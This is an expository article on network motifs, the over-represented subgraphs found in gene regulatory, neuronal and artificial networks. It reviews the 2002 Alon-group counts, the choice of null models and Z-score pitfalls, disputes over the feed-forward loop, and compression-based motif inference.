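# Network motifs in biological and artificial neural networks: what over-represented subgraphs do and do not imply

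## What a network motif is, and the claims made from one

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that appears in a network more often than in randomised versions of the same network. The network's parts can be almost anything, such as genes that regulate one another, neurons linked by synapses, species that eat one another, or logic gates on a chip. Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel introduced the term in 2002 in a study of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and biologists took it up quickly. In *Network motifs and their origins*, Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019) reported about 860 citations a year for four of the group's papers. Researchers have since looked for motifs in maps of nervous systems, in trained artificial neural networks, and in diagrams of the computation inside language models.

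Motifs are appealing because nobody can understand a network of several hundred genes as a whole. If a few small circuits recur throughout the network, and each has a known function, a biologist could read it roughly as an engineer reads a circuit diagram. This depends on knowing what each circuit does, which counting how often it occurs does not establish by itself.

### Graphs and small patterns

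A directed graph consists of nodes and edges that run from one node to another. A node's in-degree is the number of edges that arrive at it, and its out-degree is the number that leave it. An edge can have a sign, which is plus if the source node raises the target's activity and minus if it lowers it.

Pick any three nodes, keep every edge that runs between them, and the result is an induced subgraph. Keep only some of those edges and it is a partial subgraph (a "non-induced" one in the vocabulary of Patra and Mohapatra (2020), whose *Review of tools and algorithms for network motif discovery in biological networks* covers the software for such searches). These are the patterns that matter most here:

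| Pattern | Edges |
|---|---|
| Chain | X→Y, Y→Z |
| Fan-out | X→Y, X→Z |
| Fan-in | X→Z, Y→Z |
| Feed-forward loop | X→Y, Y→Z, X→Z |
| Three-node cycle | X→Y, Y→Z, Z→X |
| Reciprocal pair | X→Y, Y→X |
| Bi-fan | X→Z, X→W, Y→Z, Y→W |
| Bi-parallel | X→Y, X→Z, Y→W, Z→W |

Motif counts depend on whether the subgraphs counted are induced or partial. Removing one edge from a feed-forward loop leaves a chain, a fan-in or a fan-out, depending on the edge. A count of partial subgraphs therefore includes every feed-forward loop again as one of each. A count of induced subgraphs includes it only as a feed-forward loop, and includes the other three patterns only where no edge joins the third pair of nodes.

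Three nodes can form 13 different connected directed subgraphs, and four nodes can form 199. Of the 13, only the first five in the table have no reciprocal pair.

Feed-forward loops can be divided further by the signs of their edges. X affects Z directly and also indirectly through Y. The sign of the indirect path is the product of the signs of its two edges, so if X represses Y and Y represses Z, X raises Z through that path. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect paths have the same sign and incoherent otherwise. Each of the three edges can be positive or negative, which gives eight types of loop, four coherent and four incoherent.

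### What the graph leaves out

The gene graph that started the field comes from *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002). Each node is an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single RNA molecule. An edge runs from one operon to another if the first encodes a transcription factor (a protein that binds DNA and turns genes up or down) that binds a regulatory site of the second. The group extended an existing database with a literature search, which gave 424 operons, 116 transcription factors and 577 interactions. They merged multiple binding sites into single edges and labelled an edge "dual" if the merged sites had opposite signs.

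A transcription graph shows which operons regulate which others, but not how strongly or how fast, or whether an operon with two activators needs both or only one. It also omits direct interactions between proteins, which often take less than a second, while transcription takes minutes. Shen-Orr and colleagues point out that in *E. coli* these faster interactions form the many feedback loops that the transcription graph lacks.

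A connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses in all or part of a nervous system, becomes a graph when each neuron becomes a node and each synaptic connection an edge. The analyst has to decide how many synapses count as a connection. For the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Alon's group used a threshold of five synapses in 2002, which gave a graph of 252 neurons and 509 edges. In 2004 they dropped the threshold, and their graph of the same animal had 280 neurons and 2,170 edges, more than four times as many edges as before. Neither graph records signal delays or whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target.

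To turn an artificial neural network into a graph, the analyst treats units as nodes and weights as edges, and discards the strength and sign of each weight even though both are known exactly. Some information has to be discarded, because every unit in a standard layer connects to every unit in the next, and a graph with all possible edges has no informative pattern. The analyst therefore drops small weights or studies a network that has already been pruned. The architecture also fixes some subgraph counts in advance. A network whose edges run only from one layer to the next contains no feed-forward loops, because X→Y→Z spans two layers and an edge from X to Z would have to skip one.

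### The counts of 2002

Shen-Orr and colleagues scanned the *E. coli* graph for every connected pattern of three and four nodes, then did the same in 1,000 randomised networks in which each node kept its number of incoming and outgoing edges. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, extended the search to yeast, the worm, food webs, electronic circuits and the World Wide Web. They expressed the excess of a pattern as a Z-score:

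Z = (N_real − mean of N_rand) / standard deviation of N_rand

where N_real is the count in the real network and N_rand the count in a randomised one. The recipe was not new. Stone and colleagues trace the randomisation, with row and column totals of the data held fixed, to a 1979 study of which species share islands, and the Z-score for a small pattern to ecological work of 1988 and 1992. Sociologists were counting three-person patterns in the 1970s.

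Milo and colleagues required more than a high Z-score to call a pattern a motif. Their *Supplementary Web material* sets three conditions: fewer than 1% of randomised networks may contain the pattern at least as often as the real network does, the pattern must occur at least four times with entirely different nodes, and the real count must exceed the random mean by more than 10%. The last condition excludes patterns whose excess is statistically significant but very small.

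These are the results of Milo and colleagues for the three organisms:

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised (mean ± SD) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
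| *C. elegans* neurons | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

The feed-forward loop became famous for appearing in both genes and neurons, but the table gives some reason for caution about that pairing. The loop is about six times as common in the two gene networks as in the randomised graphs, but only 1.4 times as common in the worm. Both excesses pass the test, so the loop counts as a motif in all three networks despite the difference in size. The bi-parallel is the more striking pattern in the worm.

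One pair of regulators often controls several operons, and each operon adds a loop, so the 40 loops in *E. coli* are not 40 separate pieces of evidence. Shen-Orr and colleagues group them into 22 systems under 10 top-level transcription factors. The signs of the interactions are more informative, because the excess is mostly in coherent loops (34, against an expected 4.4 ± 3) rather than incoherent ones (6, against 2.5 ± 2). An explanation based only on the unsigned wiring will not account for that difference.

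In the same paper, Shen-Orr and colleagues describe two larger patterns. In a single-input module, one transcription factor alone controls a set of operons, all with the same sign, which makes it an elaborate fan-out. A dense overlapping regulon is a layer of operons controlled by overlapping combinations of transcription factors. This is the early form of the fan-in idea, that the interesting computation happens where many inputs converge. They found six such layers, with over 70% of the operons connected to them, and suggested that the layers may be the core of the network's computation. Each operon in a layer usually has its own combination of inputs. In rare cases, several operons share exactly the same inputs with the same signs, and they call such a group a multi-input module.

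This kind of test cannot find an excess of plain fan-ins, because a node with k incoming edges always has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and the randomised networks preserve k. The sharing of inputs can exceed chance, and the group found that 203 pairs of operons had two transcription factors in common, against 57 ± 14 expected. The table gives the same bi-fan count but a different expected value, because Milo and colleagues also held the three-node counts fixed. The boundaries of the layers are less certain than these numbers, since they depend on the settings of a clustering algorithm, and the paper says that other rules would group the operons somewhat differently.

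### Superfamilies

Z-scores tend to grow with the size of a network, so they are a poor basis for comparing a worm with the Web. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of evolved and designed networks*, dealt with this by computing the Z-score of each of the 13 three-node patterns and dividing the whole list by its length as a vector:

SP_i = Z_i / √(ΣZ_j²)

The resulting significance profile keeps the relative sizes of the scores and discards their absolute sizes. Networks from unrelated fields fell into groups with similar profiles. The profiles of four transcription networks from two bacteria and yeast correlated with one another above 0.99. A different group included networks of signalling in mammalian cells, of genes that guide development in fruit flies and sea urchins, and of neurons in *C. elegans*. Networks of web pages had profiles similar to those of social networks.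 Word networks built from English, French, Spanish and Japanese texts, with an edge from each word to the next, also had similar profiles.

The paper suggests that speed explains the difference between the two biological groups. Bacteria and yeast must react to stress or a new nutrient within minutes, about as long as a single step of gene regulation takes, so long cascades would be too slow. In the other group, each step is much faster than the response the organism needs, so there is time for cascades and feedback. This is a good hypothesis, but a fairly bold one to base on 13 numbers.

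The 0.99 correlation among the microbes is less impressive than it sounds. Fixing every node's degrees also fixes the total number of fan-ins, fan-outs and chains, including those inside feed-forward loops. So in a graph without cycles or reciprocal pairs, each additional feed-forward loop removes exactly one open fan-in, one open fan-out and one open chain. If the loop has a score of z, the other three have scores of −z, the vector has length 2z, and the profile is ½, −½, −½, −½ for any positive z. The *E. coli* graph has no cycles, and Milo and colleagues removed the one or two reciprocal pairs in the yeast graphs before computing the profiles. Any two such networks with an excess of feed-forward loops will correlate almost perfectly. Milo and colleagues give the general rule that the 13 values have only seven degrees of freedom, yet they treat the shortage of open chains in these networks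 as a mark of shallow architecture. The networks may well be shallow, but in such a graph the shortage of open chains is the same finding as the excess of feed-forward loops.

Where reciprocal pairs are common, the profile can vary more, so a resemblance between networks is more informative, though it still need not mean that they serve a common purpose. The same paper reports that a random graph with edges only between two groups of nodes reproduces much of the profile of the four languages, presumably because words of one class tend to follow words of another. Milo and colleagues leave open whether the networks in a superfamily resemble each other by accident, through different histories, or share circuits because they evolved to do similar tasks.

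### Four claims

One loop from *E. coli* will serve as an example. A transcription factor called Crp, which responds to a shortage of glucose, activates the gene for a second one, AraC, which responds to the sugar arabinose. Both then activate the *araBAD* genes, whose products break arabinose down. It is a coherent feed-forward loop, and someone who calls it a functional motif could mean any of these:

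- **Frequency.** Loops like this are more common in the *E. coli* graph than in a stated set of randomised graphs.
- **Selection.** They are common because natural selection (or training, in an artificial network) favoured what they do.
- **Behaviour.** A loop with these signs and this logic responds to its input in a characteristic way, for example by ignoring a brief signal.
- **Causal role.** This particular loop does that in a living *E. coli*, and the cell's handling of arabinose depends on it.

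Researchers easily slip from one of these claims to another. In the body of their paper, Shen-Orr and colleagues write cautiously that the high frequency of motifs "suggests that they may have specific functions", but their abstract states without qualification that "Each network motif has a specific function in determining gene expression". Patra and Mohapatra, reviewing the field 18 years later, take the higher frequency of motifs as a sign of both evolutionary causes and functional importance in a single sentence.

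Counting can settle whether a subgraph is over-represented, but only relative to a particular graph and a particular null model, the set of random networks that supplies the expected count. Milo and colleagues reported in 2002 that feed-forward loops were under-represented in food webs. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, found them strongly over-represented in the food web of Little Rock Lake, one of the seven food webs in the earlier study. Both results come from counting, so the difference must come from the version of the graph, the counting rule or the random networks. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) disputes the excess itself, reporting that common subgraphs occur about as often in several large biological networks as in corresponding random ones.

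The most doubtful inference is from a motif's frequency to selection for it. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, built a toy network in which nearby nodes were more likely to connect, and found the worm's three motifs over-represented in it although nothing had selected them. An excess over random wiring shows that the wiring was not purely random, but selection for the motif is only one of several possible explanations. Historical evidence would be better, and Artzy-Randrup and colleagues propose testing whether diverse organisms control the same protein through the same motif. Simulated evolution, with and without selection for a task, also provides relevant evidence.

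A subgraph that is not over-represented may still have a function. Selection may have shaped a circuit that occurs only once, and counting subgraphs will not detect it. Milo and colleagues noted in 2002 that their method would miss patterns that are functionally important but not statistically significant.

How often a pattern occurs is irrelevant to the claim about its behaviour. The evidence for that claim is a mathematical model or an experiment on the isolated circuit, and a pattern that occurred only once in nature could still have a well-defined behaviour. But the model must include details that the graph omits. When Shen-Orr and colleagues derived the filtering of brief signals, they assumed that Z requires X and Y together. They could cite evidence that *araBAD* works like this, but the three edges alone do not imply it. The behaviour therefore depends on signs, logic and rates as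 well as wiring, and a count of wiring patterns groups together circuits that may behave differently.

This is the best case for functional motifs. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* states that theory and experiment had both shown that the motifs of *E. coli* perform specific information-processing tasks. If that is right for the circuits tested, the toy network does not refute it, since Artzy-Randrup and colleagues criticize an inference from counts, and they credit the motif approach with stimulating this work. It is still unclear how far results for a few tested loops extend to the rest. Gorochowski and colleagues describe the functional importance of motifs as "often uncertain and contested", because nobody knows how much a motif's function depends on its parameters and its place in the network. For example, a loop that can filter out brief signals filters nothing if it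 never receives them, or if AraC is always plentiful.

The causal-role claim therefore needs an intervention, in which an experimenter cuts or alters the edge from Crp to *araBAD* in the living cell, leaves the rest alone, and observes what changes. A circuit's causal role, in this sense, is what it does in the system now. Its selected function is the effect for which evolution or training kept it. Philosophers of biology have long separated the two, usually with the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors rely on the noise, but hearts exist because they pump blood.

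A circuit's current causal role can differ from the function it was selected for. A chance mutation can create a feed-forward loop that filters noise from the day it appears, before selection has had time to act on it. A bacterium can also carry a circuit that selection favoured in its ancestors for handling a sugar it no longer encounters. Deleting an edge tests what a circuit does now but not whether it was selected for that role, while comparing species gives evidence mainly about its history. Both kinds of test are unusually easy to run on trained networks. An experimenter can set a weight to zero and watch the output, and can also repeat the training from another starting point or on another task to see whether the circuit reappears.

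## Counting subgraphs against randomised networks

Of the four claims, counting can settle only the one about frequency, and even that depends on choices that readers cannot see in the final Z-score.

### The procedure

1. List every connected set of three nodes (or four, or five) and sort the induced subgraphs by pattern.
2. Make a randomised copy of the network. Pick two edges at random, U→V and X→Y, and replace them with U→Y and X→V, unless a new edge already exists or would join a node to itself. Every node keeps its in-degree and out-degree. Repeat until little of the original wiring is left.
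3. Count the patterns in the copy by the same rule.
4. Do this for hundreds or thousands of copies, and compute the mean, the standard deviation and Z. Alternatively, take the fraction of copies that contain the pattern at least as often as the real network does. This fraction estimates the p-value, the probability of so high a count under the null model.
5. Correct for the number of patterns tested.

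For the yeast gene network, *Topological basis of signal integration in the transcriptional-regulatory network of the yeast* reports 100 randomised copies with 100,000 swaps each, which moved each edge about 60 times. *Enrichment and aggregation of topological motifs are independent organizational principles* (2011) describes one quicker way to generate random networks with the same degrees. The method splits the edges into a list of sources and a list of targets, shuffles the targets, and repairs any edge that now joins a node to itself. Shuffling can also produce the same edge twice, so a program that generates simple graphs must handle duplicates too.

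Step 5 matters more as the patterns get larger. With 13 three-node patterns and a threshold of 5%, a network with no real structure should yield 0.65 false motifs on average. Fodor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* that there are over 1.5 million six-node patterns, so roughly one of them should reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This guards against false motifs but can require a lot of computation. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024) calculate in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* that, with roughly 10,000 five-node patterns, a raw p-value must be below 5 × 10⁻⁶ to be significant at the 5% level. Estimating such a p-value directly would take about a million random networks,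 with a full subgraph count for each.

Some searches skip the correction for multiple testing and report long lists of motifs. Fodor and colleagues cite a study of gene regulation in human cells that tested the 13 three-node patterns at a threshold of 0.05 and declared 12 of them motifs, so the label did little to distinguish between patterns.

### What the random networks hold fixed

"More often than chance" has no meaning until someone says what chance may change. These are the main options:

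| The random networks keep | An excess over them may still come from |
|---|---|
| The number of nodes and edges | Hubs, reciprocal pairs, and everything below |
| Each node's in-degree and out-degree | A general tendency to reciprocate, a lack of cycles, distance |
| Degrees, and each node's number of reciprocal pairs | A lack of cycles, distance |
| Degrees, and the absence of cycles | Distance, or a division of the nodes into layers |
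| The counts of smaller patterns | Structure too large for those patterns to capture |
| How connection varies with distance | Hubs or cell types, unless these are fixed too |

The choice of random network can greatly change the expected count. If 577 edges fall at random among the 424 operons of the *E. coli* graph, the expected number of feed-forward loops is about 2.5. There are 424 × 423 × 422 ways to assign the roles X, Y and Z, and each of the three edges exists with probability 577/(424 × 423). Milo and colleagues got 7 when they kept every node's degrees fixed. The difference is much larger in a yeast network of 3,459 nodes and 7,014 edges that Konagurthu and Lesk analysed in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*. The same arithmetic gives about 8 loops for edges placed at random. Their random networks with fixed degrees contained 993.5 on average,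 and the real network has 997.

Hubs can produce many feed-forward loops by chance. If one regulator controls hundreds of genes and also controls a second regulator with hundreds of targets, the two will share many targets by chance, and each shared target completes a loop. A test that fixes only the number of edges doesn't account for this, so it would lead researchers to attribute all of those loops to something other than the hubs.

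Reciprocal pairs cause the same problem. If a network has many of them and the random networks have few, patterns that contain a reciprocal pair will tend to look over-represented. Bénichou and colleagues tested this by generating random networks with no planted motifs from four null models, which fix either the number of edges or the degrees, with or without reciprocity. The networks matched the size of a fruit-fly brain region with 198 neurons and 6,499 edges. When the motif test used the same null model that had generated the network, it found almost no motifs. When it used the wrong one, it could find spurious motifs even after a Bonferroni correction for more than 9,500 patterns, and someone studying a real network does not know which model generated it.

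A larger pattern can also be over-represented just because it contains a smaller pattern that is. A network with a surplus of triangles will also have a surplus of four-node patterns that contain a triangle. For this reason, Milo and colleagues held the three-node counts fixed when they tested four-node patterns, and Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii compared patterns in the worm's nervous system with what the statistics of smaller patterns would predict. Fixing subgraph counts while rewiring takes much more computing than fixing degrees, and many searches don't do it.

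Artzy-Randrup and colleagues used a toy network to argue that subgraphs can be over-represented because the randomised networks ignore distance. They placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and joined pairs at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. Compared with 2,000 randomised versions, the toy network had Z-scores above 2 for all three of the worm's motifs. Edge swaps make the probability of a connection independent of distance, so the randomised networks lose the local clusters in which small dense patterns form.

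The toy network proves that local wiring is enough to produce such motifs. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also conclude that the worm's motifs are more likely to come from local wiring than from selection, but the toy network is weak evidence for that. They say they did not set out to model the worm realistically. A stronger test would randomise the worm's own graph while preserving its relation between distance and connection, then measure how much of the excess remains. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, but Chen, Matejek and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, still list the missing spatial information among the valid criticisms of the 2002 method.

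One test of the distance explanation does not require the nodes' coordinates. Distance affects whether two nodes connect, but does not by itself affect the direction of the edge. If the three edges of a triangle get their directions at random, six of the eight possible outcomes are feed-forward loops and two are cycles, as Konagurthu and Lesk count them. Wiring by distance alone should therefore produce about one three-node cycle for every three feed-forward loops, and a network with far fewer cycles needs some further explanation.

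Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made a similar point about growth. They built networks by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Feed-forward loops were over-represented when edges ran from older nodes to newer ones and under-represented when each edge got a random direction, although neither rule has any preference for loops. Cycles may account for part of the difference. A network whose edges all run from old to new has no cycles, so every triangle in it is a feed-forward loop, whereas edge swaps can create cycles in the randomised copies. A null model that also ruled out cycles would remove that part of the difference.

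### One free number

The near-identical profiles of the microbes' gene networks came from a simple trade-off: with degrees fixed, each extra feed-forward loop costs one open fan-in, one open fan-out and one open chain. The proof is short. Take a directed graph with no reciprocal pairs and no three-node cycles, which includes every acyclic graph, and consider a node with k_in incoming edges. It has k_in(k_in − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. The two source nodes in a pair either have no edge between them, which makes an open fan-in, or have one edge between them, which makes a feed-forward loop with this node as Z. Every loop has exactly one Z, so summing over all nodes counts each loop once. The same argument works for pairs of outgoing edges, which meet at X, and for pairs of one incoming and one outgoing edge, which meet at Y:

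fan-ins + feed-forward loops = Σ k_in(k_in − 1)/2

fan-outs + feed-forward loops = Σ k_out(k_out − 1)/2

chains + feed-forward loops = Σ k_in × k_out

The right-hand sides depend only on the degrees, so randomised networks that keep the degrees also keep these three sums, and the number of feed-forward loops fixes the other three counts. (If there are three-node cycles, each one uses up three chains, and the third line needs an extra term of three times the number of cycles.)

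A graph with four edges is enough to see this: 1→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 4→5. The first three edges form a feed-forward loop. Swap the targets of the last two edges, so that 2→3 and 4→5 become 2→5 and 4→3. The loop is gone. In its place are a fan-in (1 and 4 both feed 3), a fan-out (1 feeds 2 and 3) and a chain (1→2→5). No node's degrees have changed. In fact only four simple graphs on these five labelled nodes have these degrees:

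| Edges | Feed-forward loops | Fan-ins | Fan-outs | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 4→5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2, 1→3, 2→5, 4→3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→2, 1→5, 2→3, 4→3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→3, 1→5, 2→3, 4→2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four graphs are equally likely, the mean number of feed-forward loops is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first graph then has a Z-score of 1.73 for the feed-forward loop and −1.73 for each of the other three patterns. Any one of these scores determines the other three.

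Ginoza and Mugler (2009), in *Network motifs come in sets*, found the same opposite Z-scores in real data. Only these four three-node patterns occur in the *E. coli* graph, and under three different algorithms for making random networks, the Z-scores of the three open patterns were equal or very close to the negative of the loop's score. They explained that swapping any edge of a loop with an outside edge leaves one fewer loop and one more of each open pattern. The match is not always exact because swaps occasionally create a cycle.

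They also used mutual information to look for sets of linked patterns where no simple identity was available. Mutual information measures how much knowing one count reduces uncertainty about another, and they tracked it throughout the randomisation. In yeast, they found further sets among the patterns with reciprocal pairs. The four-node patterns also formed sets, but these were harder to interpret. The bi-fan was not strongly tied to any other pattern in either organism, so its excess is a more independent finding than, for example, a shortage of chains.

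The link is tight only among networks with the same degrees. *Motifs in Triadic Random Graphs based on Steiner Triple Systems* (2013) compares counts across many different networks, where the sums on the right-hand side can vary. Two of the open patterns still rose and fell together, and both became less common as feed-forward loops became more common, but the third hardly correlated with them.

Researchers disagree about where the correlations come from. Ginoza and Mugler call them "artifacts of the algorithm used to generate the ensemble of randomized networks". Fodor and colleagues answer that correlations can occur even when a program draws every permitted network with equal probability, and the identities show that they are right for the three-node case. In the five-node example, the counts move together because the degrees are fixed, so sampling the four graphs better would not change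 that. A null model that let the degrees vary would change it, because the three sums would then vary too.

Anyone testing an acyclic network against a degree-preserving null should therefore treat the three-node patterns as a single test, so a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests is too strict. The identities apply to any acyclic graph, including those derived from artificial networks.

### From a Z-score to a probability

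If the count in the five-node example followed a bell curve, a Z-score of 1.73 or more would have a probability of about 4%, which many researchers would report as significant. The actual probability is 25%, because one graph in four has the loop. The two probabilities differ because the count takes only two values, which a bell curve describes poorly, not because of a sampling error.

A real network has many more possible counts, but Fodor and colleagues show that the problem persists in large networks. They construct families of networks in which the number of copies of a pattern follows a Poisson distribution, a binomial distribution, or one with several peaks. The count of one pattern is binomial in one family and has several peaks in another. When there are several peaks, a count farther from the mean can be more likely than one closer to it, and in that case a Z-score does not clearly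 measure how surprising a count is. They also found strongly non-normal counts in the *E. coli* gene network.

Fodor and colleagues' most striking example comes from a study of protein interactions in the fruit fly, which reported Z-scores as high as 2,011.9. Under a normal distribution, that score corresponds to a probability of about 10 to the power of −878,959. They calculated a crude lower limit for the probability of any pattern in that network and got 10 to the power of −20,538. The first figure is more than 858,000 orders of magnitude below that limit, so it cannot be right. The pattern may well occur more often than expected by chance, but the Z-score cannot measure how unlikely it is.

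The estimates can also be unstable. When Fodor and colleagues ran the swapping method four times on the *E. coli* gene network, the p-value for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. This is partly because swapping moves through the space of networks step by step, so successive samples resemble one another. Some implementations also visit certain networks too often. In the small example, a valid swap can lead from the first of the four graphs to any of the other three. The third graph also has three neighbours, but the second and fourth have only two each. A program that records the graph after each successful swap will therefore visit the graph with the loop 30% of the time instead of 25%. Recording each rejected swap as a step in which the graph stays the same corrects this bias. Even then, swaps cannot always reach every network. For example, a lone three-node cycle can never turn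 into its mirror image, because each possible swap would join a node to itself.

Large Z-scores can still be informative. If 40 loops occur in the real network and none of 1,000 well-mixed copies has more than 20, the excess is real relative to that null, whatever the shape of the distribution. The p-value is then below about one in a thousand, which is the lowest bound that 1,000 copies can give. That bound is low enough for testing 13 patterns but far too high for testing 10,000. Fodor and colleagues also warn against confusing the number of times a pattern occurs with its concentration, which is its share of all connected subgraphs of the same size. Software often reports concentration because it is easier to estimate by sampling. Their paper gives a family of networks in which the two measures always move in opposite directions, so a pattern can be a motif on one measure only if it is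 unusually rare on the other.

### A disputed count in *E. coli*

Konagurthu and Lesk went further than the other critics and denied that there was an excess to explain. They counted patterns in six yeast networks, one *E. coli* network and one signalling network from a type of hippocampal neuron, and compared each with 1,000 random networks with the same degrees. In the 2002 *E. coli* graph, they found the same 40 feed-forward loops as Milo and colleagues. But their random networks contained 24.1 ± 12.3 loops rather than 7 ± 3, which reduces the Z-score from 10 to 1.3.

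Across all eight networks and five patterns, five reported Z-scores are above 2 or below −2. Chance alone would give about two such scores in 40 independent tests, so five is a little high, although these tests are not independent because several of the yeast networks overlap. Two of the five scores indicate fewer bi-fans than in the randomised networks.

Much of the disagreement with the 2002 papers about the bi-fan comes from the counting rule. Konagurthu and Lesk count a bi-fan only if two regulators share exactly two targets and these four nodes are not part of a larger complete block. If two regulators share ten targets, the 2002 rule counts 45 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets, while Konagurthu and Lesk count no bi-fans and one multi-input module. In *E. coli*, their rule leaves 17 bi-fans instead of 203. Counting the block once is a reasonable way to avoid inflated numbers, but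 the two rules count different things, so neither result refutes the other.

Differing definitions cannot explain the disagreement over the feed-forward loop, since both groups define it in the same way. Konagurthu and Lesk made their random networks by giving each node a number of loose edge ends and joining the ends at random. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues acknowledge that this method has biases when the result must be a simple graph, and they describe edge swapping as more uniform. These biases do not seem to explain the disagreement, because Konagurthu and Lesk repeated the *E. coli* test with edge swaps and report similar results. Ginoza and Mugler, by contrast, say that the loop's excess in *E. coli* holds under almost any common null model. But they used the Alon group's data and software, so their result does not rule out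 an error in the original program.

The two expected values, an average of 7 with a standard deviation of 3 and an average of 24 with a standard deviation of 12, cannot both be right for uniform samples from the same set of networks. Either the samples came from different sets of graphs, or at least one program is faulty. The agreement between three algorithms is some evidence, and so is the agreement between Konagurthu and Lesk's two. Running an independent program on the same public data would be the obvious way to decide.

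They also point out that most feed-forward loops contain at least one hub, and that hubs favour these loops over cycles. Suppose a node has 2 incoming and 20 outgoing edges, and add one edge at random between two of its neighbours. They calculate that this creates a feed-forward loop with probability 0.91 and a cycle with probability 0.09. This explains well why real networks have many more feed-forward loops than cycles, and it weakens the argument that selection must have removed the cycles. It cannot explain an excess of loops over degree-preserving random networks, because those networks have the same hubs. If the expected number in *E. coli* really is 7, that figure already includes the effect of hubs, and the other 33 loops need a different explanation.

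### Copies that share the same nodes

A subgraph's count can pass every test above even if all the copies lie in one small part of the network. Chen and colleagues discuss a fifteen-node pattern that occurs around 30,000 times in a map of protein interactions in yeast, all within fewer than 30 proteins. The pattern includes three nodes with no edges between them and four nodes that all connect to one another. The network contains a set of twelve unconnected proteins and a set of nine fully connected ones, placed so that any three from the first set and any four from the second can complete the pattern. There are 220 ways to choose the three and 126 ways to choose the four, which gives 27,720 copies. Chen and colleagues call this a combinatorial artefact, and it is hard to see the pattern as a building block that evolution used thousands of times.

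To detect such cases, they define a pattern as (f, q)-spanning if a fraction q of the nodes contains a fraction f of its copies. If f is close to 1 and q is close to 0, a small share of the nodes contains nearly all the copies. Finding the smallest such set of nodes is computationally hard, so their program uses a heuristic that repeatedly removes the nodes that take part in the fewest copies, keeps the dense part, and stops when it has covered the fraction f.

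The feed-forward loop did well on this test. It was (0.8, 0.61)-spanning, meaning that the program used 61% of the nodes to cover 80% of the loops. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop's significance is not an artefact. The program does not necessarily find the smallest possible set of nodes, so 61% is an upper limit, but it is a much larger share than 30 proteins in an entire network.

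Loops can be spread out and still not be independent of one another. In the large yeast network, 961 of the 997 loops share their edge from X to Y with another loop, and Konagurthu and Lesk group these 961 under 114 such edges. The other 36 loops each have their own edge from X to Y, so all 997 loops are built on 150 pairs of regulators. If evolution added one edge between two hubs that already shared many targets, dozens of loops would have appeared at once.

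*Enrichment and aggregation of topological motifs are independent organizational principles* tests the clustering of a motif's copies separately from their number. A Z-score for the total combines the two. The paper's random networks keep the real network's degrees and its total number of copies of the motif. After shuffling, the program breaks existing copies or completes unfinished ones until the total matches the real network. Researchers can then test whether the real copies overlap more than the same number would if they had formed at random.

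### Scoring motifs by compression

Most of these problems come from testing one pattern at a time against one null model chosen in advance. Bénichou and colleagues instead compare competing descriptions of the whole network. They start from the principle that any regularity makes data easier to compress. If a network contains the same small circuit many times, describing the circuit once and listing where the copies go should give a shorter description than listing every edge separately.

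Their program picks one copy of a pattern and contracts it to a single "supernode", which inherits all the edges between the copy and the rest of the network. It repeats this with other copies, which must not overlap. The full description then has four parts, and the score is their total length in bits:

- the list of patterns used and how often each occurs;
- the reduced network of ordinary nodes and supernodes;
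- which nodes are supernodes, and which pattern each one stands for;
- whatever else is necessary to rebuild the original exactly, such as which node plays which role inside each copy and which of them each outside edge attaches to.

Using a motif therefore adds bits to the description. The program searches 9,579 patterns of three to five nodes, so naming one takes log₂ 9,579, or about 13 bits, which serves as a correction for multiple tests. Each copy of a feed-forward loop takes another 2.6 bits to specify which of its three nodes is X, which is Y and which is Z, since there are six ways to assign them. A group in which every node connects to every other has no distinct roles, so it doesn't need these extra bits. Outside edges also add to the length. If a node outside the copy sends one edge into a three-node supernode, the description needs 1.6 bits to specify which of the three it reaches.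 A motif is worth including only if the edges it hides save more bits than all of this adds. If two patterns explain the same edges, the program gains little by including both, so the scoring takes account of correlated patterns.

At each step the program samples a batch of possible contractions and makes the one that shortens the description most. When no allowed contraction is left, it returns to the shortest description it found along the way. Bénichou and colleagues ran it 100 times for each of four base models of the reduced network: edge count only, degrees, and each of these with reciprocal pairs. They also computed the length of a motif-free description under each model, and chose the shortest description overall. Because this comparison includes the motif-free descriptions, nobody has to pick the null model in advance. If fixing the degrees alone gives the shortest description, the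 program reports no motifs.

If a particular null model generated the network, the probability that another description is shorter than the null model's by K bits or more is at most 2^−K, which is less than one in a thousand for a saving of 10 bits. Bénichou and colleagues caution that this limit is not guaranteed when the null model has parameters to fit, as the degree-preserving ones do.

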